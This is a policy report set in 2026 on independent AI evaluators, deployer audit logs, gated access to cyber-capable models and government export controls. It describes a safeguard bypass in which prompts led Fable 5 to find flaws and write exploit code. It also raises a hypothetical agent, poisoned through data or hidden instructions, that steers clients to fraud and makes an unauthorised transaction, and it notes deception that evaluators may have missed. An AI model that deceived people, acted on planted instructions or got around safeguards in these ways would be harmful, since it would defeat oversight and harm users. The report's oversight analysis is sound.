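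Wijk and colleagues found that these agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was deceptive. The researchers noticed no deliberate lies, but were not confident that they would have caught any. They checked what they could by hand.

An access agreement should therefore also cover time, computing capacity and a choice of tools. OpenAI gave the researchers about $400,000 of free use of its models and raised their usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. Without this capacity, permission to read the transcripts would have been much less useful. Having a second model, from another developer, read the same transcripts would have given some protection against shared blind spots.

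METR's new agreement is better in one respect because it allows experiments as well as reading. If METR suspects that a model misbehaves only under certain conditions, it can test checkpoints from the training run under those conditions. In the summer, it could only look for cases where those conditions had happened to occur.

### Money and future access

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman objects that evaluators depend on the industry for money and future access. These two kinds of dependence need different remedies, and evaluators have dealt with financial dependence more successfully.

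METR and Transluce both refuse payment for this work. They accept free computing, but an evaluator can't pay salaries with it, so losing it would end a project without threatening the organisation. Someone else therefore has to pay the staff, and donors may not be able to support permanent teams at every leading developer. Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. A levy on developers, distributed by a neutral body, could raise the money without letting each company pay its own evaluator.

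Evaluators' dependence on companies for future access is harder to avoid. Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They say these considerations affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

This admission should count in the researchers' favour, but it also shows that they could feel pressure without anyone at OpenAI threatening them. An evaluator who hopes to be useful in the next incident has a respectable reason to soften parts of the report on this one, and readers can't tell which parts were softened. The pressure would be weaker if several evaluators worked at each company, since a developer that removed one would still be evaluated by the others, and weaker still if someone other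 than the developer chose them.

### Do findings change anything?

Evaluators' findings may also change little, however good they are. A study of company responses by the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, is relevant to this doubt. The terms that OpenAI and the evaluators have described don't let an evaluator stop a training run or delay a release, so embedded evaluation so far relies on developers being willing to hold a model back. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to do so.

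There are some signs that outsiders' findings have effects. When the Hugging Face researchers identified gaps in their data, OpenAI filled them within weeks. Goodfire's work is meant to change OpenAI's training directly, and its main readers are the people who can make those changes. METR's report on Anthropic had an effect outside the company by giving supporters of regulation something concrete to cite.

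These changes affected an investigation, a plan and a public debate, but they do not show that a company has held back a profitable model because an embedded evaluator objected. The first results of OpenAI's agreements had not yet appeared in early December, so it was too soon to expect such a case. Evaluators could make such cases easier to identify by listing their recommendations in each report and recording in the next one what the company had done about them. A regulator could then see which warnings a developer had ignored, and in the European Union the Commission could use its own powers to follow them up.

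### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has applied the same idea since the late 1970s by stationing resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. They work at the plant every day, watch operations, check equipment and attend meetings.

Federal rules require the plant to give inspectors immediate access, "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to the usual safety and security checks. Altman promised almost exactly this kind of access, but the inspectors have it by law. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. The plant must also provide office space for the inspectors.

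The commission chooses the inspectors and has traditionally limited how long they stay at one site, so that they don't grow too close to its staff. Compulsory fees from plants cover much of the commission's budget, but a plant can't replace its inspectors or cut their pay after a bad report. The commission publishes most inspection reports, and it can fine a plant or order it to shut down.

Even so, inspectors sometimes miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to contain the pressure. Resident inspectors had been at the plant for years while the damage developed. Brookings' objection evidently also applies to inspectors with full legal powers.

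The comparison with AI fails in some of the same ways as the one with bank examiners, because developers need no licence and evaluators often have to invent the test as well as apply it. AI systems also change faster than a plant, whose design stays much the same for decades. A developer may train several new models in a year, so an evaluator who is away for six months may have to learn the systems again.

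Governments could still adopt some of these arrangements before anyone agrees on how much risk from a model is too much. A public body could appoint embedded evaluators, pay them from compulsory fees and forbid developers from screening the evaluators' conversations with staff. An order to halt training, however, would require a technical threshold for dangerous models, or at least an official legally authorised to judge the danger without one.

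## What do deployers need in order to check the AI systems they run?

A hospital or bank that runs an AI system is responsible for how the system treats patients or customers, but it usually sees only the inputs, the outputs and its own records. If an assistant starts giving worse advice, staff can find the advice in those records, but they generally can't examine the model and may not know that it has changed.

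Article 26 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's text, will require deployers of high-risk systems to follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it works. If they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. They must also keep its automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". A deployer may therefore be responsible for noticing a problem but lack the logs that would explain it.

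### What each party can establish after an incident

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, August 2026) classifies investigations by what the investigator can access. It uses "grey-box" for the deployer's position, meaning access to deployment records such as logs and settings. Charnock and colleagues instead use the term for limited access to a model's internals, which deployers rarely have.

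In one hypothetical case, a financial advisory firm uses another company's AI agent. Over several weeks, the agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product, then makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the documents the agent consults, hidden instructions in something it read, a model update, or a weakness in the checks on transactions.

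| Investigator | What it can collect | What it can preserve | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Prompts, logs, customer history, document store, tool calls | Dated copies of the logs, documents and settings | The suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the transaction checks ran as configured (medium confidence) |
| Developer | Weights, fine-tuning data and training settings as well | Signed copies of the weights and data | Poisoned fine-tuning examples probably caused the steering (high confidence) |
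| Outside investigator | Outputs, and whatever the others hand over | Transcripts and the reported version number | The harmful pattern is real, but its cause is unclear (low confidence) |

A deployer can use its records to rule out causes on its own side. Doing so gives it reason to suspect the model, but only the developer can confirm the suspicion. The developer is also a party to the dispute, and nobody else can easily check its evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard to reproduce, so "high confidence" may be too strong.

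In the example, the outside investigator learns that the developer has already updated the model. The investigator has no verifiable, dated link between the harmful behaviour and the exact model version, settings and documents that produced it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call such a link model version attestation. Without it, an investigator may test a different model from the one that caused the harm.

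Evidence also disappears at different speeds. Activations may vanish within a single request. The full text given to the model, including any documents the system looked up, is usually lost when the request ends unless someone logs it. Weights and training data last much longer, but the developer holds them. A deployer therefore has to set up logging before anything goes wrong. Nobody has yet evaluated the proposed framework across real investigations, though this part of it needs little testing.

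### How the main audit tools work

A useful log records the full input, the output, the time, the model version and every tool call (each time the model used other software). Without the tool calls, a log might show that an agent reported a payment as complete but not which account it paid. *Auditable Agents* (2026) argues that most deployed agent systems cannot support confident answers to basic questions after an incident. It sets five conditions for a defensible audit. Investigators must be able to recover what the agent did and check the records against policy. The records must cover the agent's whole life cycle, show who was responsible and be unaltered.

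*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides this work. Agent developers build the logging and the interface for reading it, and deployers adapt it to their setting, protect the logs and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software coordinating them has to keep their records consistent.

Deployers can protect logs with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short digital fingerprint of the one before. If someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could still change an entry and rebuild the chain from there, so *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also describes anchoring the records to an outside ledger.

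A fixed model version lets a deployer keep using the same model until the developer retires it. If behaviour changes, the deployer can first look for the cause in its own prompts, documents and users. But the developer might keep the weights fixed and still change a filter or the system prompt, so the contract has to specify what stays the same.

Notice of a change is most useful in advance, when the deployer still has time to test. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends linking each new deployed version to a documented reason, an updated evaluation, an explicit approval and the version it replaced. The deployer can run its own tests in a test environment, a separate copy of the system where mistakes affect nobody. Documentation of known failures, such as lower accuracy in some languages, helps the deployer choose what to test.

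Exportable compliance records let the deployer copy its data from the developer's service into its own storage, so it keeps the evidence after the developer's retention period ends.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI offered in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both offered large customers ways to retrieve records, but what the records contained depended heavily on the product. The table draws on Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* and *Compliance API* page for its government product, and on OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* and compliance page for ChatGPT customers. Administrative events include sign-ins, new keys and changed permissions.

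| Service | What the compliance service returned | How long the records lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Enterprise | Administrative events, chats, files, and transcripts of many agent sessions | Six years for events; content followed the customer's settings |
| Claude through an API key | Administrative events only | Six years |
| Claude for Government | Administrative events only | 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Append-only logs, including conversations | 30 days |
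| OpenAI API | Administrative events only | No guaranteed period |

The biggest gap is in the API products, which a hospital or its supplier would probably use to build a specialised assistant. The compliance records for these products contain no prompts or responses, so whoever builds the assistant has to log them. This is technically easy because the builder's own software sends each prompt and receives each response. But if a supplier built the assistant, the hospital needs a contract that gives it those logs.

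Claude Enterprise offers much fuller records, but recording begins only when the customer switches it on. Transcripts include tool calls and their results, cut to 10,000 bytes each unless the customer asks for more, but omit the model's written reasoning. The session details Anthropic lists include the owner, product and times, but not the model version. Customers set up to comply with HIPAA, the American health privacy law, get records of sessions on users' machines for only two products, and only for 30 days. Sessions under a zero-retention agreement are not included. These last two limits protect patients, but a hospital may get less from the developer than an ordinary business does.

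Some of Anthropic's other tools work while a system is in use. Customers can stream events from certain products to their own servers, and the government product has a similar feed for sessions and tool calls. Anthropic's main *Compliance API* page also describes "inference hooks", which send each covered prompt to the customer's security server, where it can be blocked before it reaches the model. Anthropic also logs its own employees' access to customer data, which is useful for checking the developer's conduct.

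These services do little to help a deployer detect when a model has changed. Anthropic's compliance pages describe how to set up a test organisation for trying the record-keeping tools, but do not cover fixed model versions or notice of model changes. Both companies have long let API customers request dated model versions, though they eventually retire each one. A deployer that wants a longer overlap or more detailed notice has to negotiate for it.

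### What European law gives deployers

Article 13, in the European Commission's text, requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use. These must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, circumstances that may reduce that accuracy, known or foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. They must also explain how to collect and interpret the logs, where relevant, and describe any changes the provider had planned by the time of the system's first conformity assessment. These requirements are a good basis for documenting known failures but a weak one for notifying deployers of changes, because they don't cover updates that were unplanned at that time.

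Article 53, also in the European Commission's text, requires the developer of the underlying general-purpose model to give documentation to downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on the model, so that they understand its capabilities and limitations. The minimum contents in *Annex XII* include the model's intended tasks, its size and the type and origin of its training data, but not test results or a list of failures. A hospital that buys a finished product is only a deployer, so Article 53 doesn't require the developer to give it documents directly. Since July 31, 2026, downstream providers have been able to report developers that break these rules through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*.

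A hospital that turns a general assistant into a triage tool may itself become a provider, with a provider's duties but also stronger rights to information. Article 25, in the European Commission's text, requires the original provider to share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and to give "targeted technical access" for purposes such as testing. The original provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, as many providers presumably will.

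Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including suppliers of AI models, to agree in writing on information and technical access. Such an agreement can be hard to arrange. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that a company using a model through a cloud service may have a contract with the cloud company but none with the model's developer.

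Article 53 has applied since August 2, 2025. Articles 13, 25 and 26 were postponed for high-risk systems and will apply from December 2027 to stand-alone uses and from August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Emergency patient triage is on the Act's list of stand-alone uses, but a triage tool that counts as a medical device might come under the later date. A system already on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The July amendment also made breaches of the cooperation duties in Article 25 punishable by fines.

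### What a purchase contract can add

Public buyers can ask for these things without a new law. In June 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for American federal agencies, published a draft contract clause for large language models that process government data. According to PubKGroup's summary, the clause would give the government ownership of that data, ban training models with it, and require notification of incidents within 72 hours. According to Govly, it would also require notice of changes.

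The draft GSA clause addressed the broken chain of contracts that Schnurr describes. According to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, its duties would pass down the whole supply chain, including to developers with no direct government contract. But Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the draft exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties, so a supplier could still withhold some explanations.

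GSA issued the clause on October 1 for use before formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gave October 19 as the clause's effective date and reported that it included changes industry groups had requested. The June terms are therefore only a guide to what federal contracts now contain.

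A hospital could write similar terms into its own contract. The most useful terms would probably require the developer to keep the model version fixed for a stated period, give 30 days' notice before replacing it, with both versions available for testing, and provide full logs that identify the version. The contract could also set a deadline for the developer to answer questions after an incident. One hospital has little bargaining power against a large developer, so hospitals might do better to buy as a group.

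### A triage assistant after a model update

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant that reads a nurse's notes and suggests how urgently a patient needs care. The developer updates the model on Monday, and by Friday nurses notice that older patients with chest pain are getting less urgent ratings.

The hospital should first stop relying on those ratings, then export the logs and copy the prompts, settings and medical guidelines that the assistant uses. If the hospital changed any of these that week, the update may not have caused the pattern. A change in the patients who arrived could also explain it.

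Next, the hospital can run the same 500 past cases through the old and new versions in a test environment. Suppose 40 ratings differ, with 30 becoming less urgent and 10 more urgent. If changes in either direction were equally likely, 30 or more of the 40 would become less urgent only about 0.1 per cent of the time. The hospital would therefore have strong evidence that the new version tends to rate patients as less urgent. Doctors would still have to review the 40 cases, because some of the new ratings may be better.

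| Question | Record needed | Is the developer's help needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Which patients got which ratings? | Log of inputs and outputs | No, if the hospital keeps the log |
| Did staff follow the ratings, and was anyone harmed? | Patient records and staff decisions | No |
| Did the hospital's own prompts or guidelines change? | Dated copies of the settings and documents | No |
| Did the model change, and when? | Version identifier and change notice | Yes |
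| Does the new version rate the same cases differently? | Results from the test environment | Only to keep the old version running |
| Did the developer know of this weakness? | Known-failure documents and internal test results | Yes |
| Why did the model's behaviour change? | Weights, training data and records of the update | Yes |

If the old version is no longer available, the hospital can compare the new ratings with those in its log. This is weaker evidence because a model may rate the same case differently on different occasions, and the hospital can no longer measure how often the old version did so.

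The hospital can decide whether to keep using the assistant even if it doesn't know why the assistant changed, but it needs the developer's explanation to judge whether a proposed fix will work and whether patients with other conditions are at risk. If the developer refuses to explain, a regulator may be able to demand some of the evidence.

### Cost, patient privacy and gaming

Storage is a small part of the cost. If the hospital assesses 400 patients a day and each log entry takes 40 kilobytes, a year of logs comes to about 6 gigabytes. Staff time is much more expensive. IAPP says most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that these cover their AI systems or that someone knows how to retrieve the logs. Developers also have to pay to keep old versions running, though they can limit that expense by keeping the overlap between old and new versions short. They can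 write most of the documentation once for all customers.

Schnurr's broader concern is that suppliers may withhold their products from high-risk uses such as medicine if information duties are uncertain or excessive. The concern is reasonable, although Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in lighter duties, supported or contributed to the series that includes Schnurr's paper. Standard contract terms would reduce the uncertainty, and the AI Office may publish voluntary ones.

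Patient privacy is a more serious objection. Thieves would value a complete log of triage conversations, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that attackers can sometimes identify people even after an organisation has replaced their names with codes. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests logging fingerprints of the inputs and outputs instead of the content. A fingerprint can show that nobody has altered a record, but doctors can't read it to learn why a patient got a low rating. Unless the hospital adds a secret key, an attacker can also uncover a rating by computing the fingerprints of all five possible ratings and comparing them. A hospital could keep the full text in its patient record system, which it already has to protect, and put only keyed fingerprints and references in the audit log. Investigators could then use the references to open the cases they need.

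Disclosure can also help people game a system. If patients learned that certain words raise their urgency rating, some would use them. Attackers could similarly exploit details of the filters. Deployers usually don't need that much detail. The hospital needs to know that the assistant underrates chest pain in older patients, but not which wording gets past a filter. The developer could give such details only to vetted evaluators.

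A developer that sees the hospital's test cases could also tune the model to them. The hospital can make this harder by using new cases for each update and comparing the test results with what happens to real patients.

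## Who gets to use the most capable models before the public, and who decides?

For much of 2026, a hospital could not buy the models best at finding security flaws in its own software, because Anthropic and OpenAI gave them only to users they had approved. From June, the US government took a growing part in choosing these users. By December, the two companies had published fairly detailed conditions for applicants, but outsiders still couldn't tell when an applicant also needed the government's approval.

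### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let defenders use Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. It named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's documentation, as quoted by the software vendor WaveSpeed, access was "invitation-only" with "no self-serve sign-up".

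On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare, which had few members in the first group. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet security requirements before it got the model, but the announcement doesn't list those requirements.

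A single hospital would hardly qualify on this basis, but it might run software from a vendor that did, and many of the new partners were such vendors. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had roughly 200 partners, at most about 0.1% of that number.

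### The same model with fewer safeguards

Mythos Preview had no public version. On June 9 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong filters against misuse in cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. These partners now had the privilege of using the same model as the public with fewer tasks blocked, rather than getting a stronger model earlier.

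Anthropic did the same in November with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The two can perform almost equally well. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos scored 75.3 per cent on a benchmark of scientific research tasks and Fable 74.6 per cent, and attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The gap should be much wider on work that the safeguards are meant to stop, such as writing programs that exploit security flaws.

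Organisations can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Security teams apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and life scientists through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. The cyber program also offers advanced cyber capabilities on cheaper models.

By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse. Some businesses have agreements under which it retains nothing. For them, Anthropic is preparing a system that runs automated checks on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is available, eligible members of the cyber programme who already have such an agreement can use Mythos 5.2 under the same terms. If Anthropic later suspected one of them of misuse, it would have no stored conversations to search, even though these customers have one of its least restricted models.

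### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers above ordinary access. The table summarises OpenAI's guide to it as of late 2026.

| Tier | Who can get it | What changes | Examples of permitted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Nothing; the usual safeguards apply | Code review, patching, planning for threats |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches |
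| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on more models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and use of the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber | Authorised test attacks, exploit development |

Organisations need separate approval, in addition to Red, to use GPT-6 Cyber, a newer specialised model. Once approved, they can reach it through the API only from internet addresses agreed beforehand. Those with an agreement that OpenAI retains no data must also set up a separate system for safety checks.

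An individual who applies for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, protect the account with a physical security key and verify their identity. OpenAI may ask an organisation about its security expertise and the work it plans to do. It then weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. OpenAI can still turn down an applicant who passes the identity check or has a commercial contract.

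Users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. For example, a security firm with Red access could attack a hospital's network if the hospital hired it to, but could not let the hospital's staff use the model. OpenAI allows some wider use through a partner programme. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that approved companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco can build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their own products.

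Even after approval, the safeguards stay in place until an administrator enables Daybreak for particular people or projects. In many products, the user must also switch it on for a request. This limits the harm a thief could do with an ordinary employee's login. OpenAI can also tighten the conditions later, as it did when it gave existing individual users until October 1, 2026, to meet the security-key requirement or lose access.

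These conditions do much to make users accountable but less to make OpenAI accountable for its choices. The guide doesn't mention an appeal for rejected applicants or any outside review of OpenAI's decisions. The objection that structured access concentrates power in the developer therefore applies to Daybreak much as it did to GPT-3.

### The June order's clause on trusted partners

Alongside the 30-day government review, the executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a voluntary framework through which developers could "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access to covered frontier models. The stated aim is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order doesn't settle who decides when a developer and the government disagree about a partner.

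Another clause favours wider access, directing CISA to help government agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Its examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Glasswing would tend to leave these out because it emphasises very large impact.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

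On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different power and applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export, so the directive covered foreign nationals in the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls in this way.

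The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. An administration official, however, told Axios that another company had claimed it could bypass the safeguards on Mythos, in remarks quoted by 9to5Mac. Anthropic's version, in which the model was Fable 5, seems more likely because Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to bypass, though the two models are the same underneath.

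Anthropic then tried the tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers very little they could not already get. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but the government could repeat the test fairly easily.

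Anthropic had deliberately set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would slip through. Someone could therefore get past a filter and get the model to do only ordinary defensive work, and Anthropic believes this is what happened. The company trained a new filter that stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

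The companies and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on added ability if Anthropic's comparison is right. A common scale would make a decision to withdraw a model easier to question, though it would not bind the Commerce Department.

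Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after the public had been without the model for 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic announced at the same time that it would give the government expanded early access to its most significant models and their safeguards. It also promised to assign staff to work alongside government testers, provide computing capacity for their research, and notify the government quickly of serious bypasses. Anthropic didn't say in the announcement whether the government made these promises a condition of lifting the controls.

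The June order's disclaimer of compulsory licensing applies only to its own section on frontier models. The Commerce directive was based on export law, and according to the Axios report it required a licence for the "export, re-export or domestic transfer" of Anthropic's models. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) concluded that the administration had moved to create the licensing regime it had disclaimed. That is a strong description of a measure that covered two models from one company and lasted less than three weeks. But the measure showed other developers that the government could take a model off the market overnight.

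### The limited releases of June 26

While the controls were still in force, the government began approving groups of users. On June 26 it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that around 100 organisations were included. Glasswing had expanded to more than 15 countries less than a month earlier, but its newest model was now available only to Americans. Anthropic was still discussing with the government whether its other partners, including those abroad, could have access.

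On the same day, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group of trusted partners because the government had asked it to delay a broad release. Accounts of the government's role differ. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes OpenAI as saying that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) wrote that the federal government had vetted the partners. Sharing a list gives officials a chance to object, but doesn't require the company to get each name approved.

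Sam Altman called the limited release "bad news" when he announced it, and OpenAI said it did not believe this kind of process should become "the long-term default". No directive like the one to Anthropic forced OpenAI to comply, but the government had just shut down a competitor's models. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note, which is a likely inference about the company's motives, but still an inference. Twelve days after the limited release, on July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

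The restrictions divided Trump's allies. On June 13 David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic of recklessly releasing Fable 5, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). By the end of the month he was warning that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

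### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the kind of clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order had called for. Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws, confirms them, and helps decide which ones to repair first. Without coordination, several companies using the same model could each report the same flaw to one overworked maintainer. The order's clause on the clearinghouse gives it no say over who may use a model.

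CNBC nevertheless reported that week that the administration was dictating which organisations could use the latest models, a decision developers had previously made. The report, republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two unnamed people. Benzinga's summary, *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*, adds that the White House could use Gold Eagle to make these decisions and that the government might have to explicitly approve the partners for future releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, described this as a shift of power from the technology companies to the government.

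A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' AI releases. This doesn't fully address the report, because the government could leave the release to the company and still decide who got early access, as it had done with Mythos 5 in June.

The policy was also unclear to some members of Congress. Fortune (2026) reported in early August that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats had asked the administration to explain its "unpredictable approach", citing both the Anthropic directive and the request to OpenAI.

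The White House finished its framework in August but kept it secret, and officials would not say who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework could have settled the matter, since the order had envisaged that it would cover the choice of partners. Politico, cited by Fortune, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft in late July and submitted edits, though an official said the administration was talking to many more companies.

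*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. Stan's objection to the secrecy is reasonable because, if the framework contains criteria for partners, a small company cannot prepare to meet them, while three of the largest developers had a chance to shape them.

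By then, companies were eager to join the government's "trusted partner" programme. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America", but found that people outside the administration were confused about the programme.

### The rules in December 2026

As of early December, developers had set most of the public rules on early access. The June order still described a voluntary scheme, and the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had ended. Neither OpenAI's guide to Daybreak nor Anthropic's description of Mythos 5.2 mentions government approval of individual applicants.

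The unpublished framework might still require it for some models. Conner (2026) wrote on October 13 in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to the document, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The administration changed its position on British testing that month, which eased the last concern, at least for Britain.

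Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. That description fits June and early July well, when Anthropic and OpenAI both waited for official clearance. The autumn is harder to judge, because outsiders can't tell whether a company chose its partner list on its own or privately cleared it with officials. A security team applying for access to one of the strongest models could read the developer's requirements but not the government's, if there were any. A team that was turned down might never learn whether the developer or the government made the decision.

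### Government agencies as users

Some government agencies can use versions of models that no company can buy. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies that work with classified information. An ordinary model may refuse to discuss a document that appears to be secret, which makes it much less useful to an intelligence analyst, so Anthropic designed Claude Gov to refuse less often. CAISI also receives versions with fewer safeguards, but it inspects them, whereas an intelligence agency uses Claude Gov in its own work.

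An agency whose model refuses fewer requests is still bound by the limits in its contract. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over those limits. Anthropic insisted on prohibiting the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and argued that a supplier should not decide what the armed forces may do. Anthropic replied that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI made possible.

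Anthropic did not back down, and in late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that can exclude a supplier from military work. OpenAI quickly announced its own agreement to provide models for classified systems. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures challenged in that court, while a related case continued in Washington.

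The dispute shows how hard it is for a developer to enforce conditions on a government. OpenAI can cut off a security firm that breaks Daybreak's rules and lose little. But a government agency that runs a model on a classified network can probably keep the developer from seeing how it uses the model, and the government can drive away the developer's other customers.

The quarrel also makes it harder to tell why the government issued the June export directive. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI had learned from how Anthropic was treated over both the classified contract and Fable 5, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's headline presented the directive as a renewal of the quarrel. Amazon's findings may fully explain the directive. But two weeks later the government only asked OpenAI to delay a release, which could be because the risk was less urgent or because OpenAI had a better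 relationship with the government.

### The cryptography findings

A developer's own researchers use its models before anyone else does. In the months before December 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI independently discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps internet traffic secure while testing their companies' unreleased models. The two companies explained in a joint statement on December 5 that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed (Anthropic, 2026). Both promptly alerted the US government and discussed with officials how much to make public and when. They did not name any affected algorithm in the statement, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

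The public first heard about the findings from the government, in two seemingly conflicting notices on December 2. The NSA warned of "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately explain the difference. The notices could both be right if, for example, exploiting the weaknesses still takes resources that few attackers have. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the companies and the administration coordinated their statements on December 5, after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

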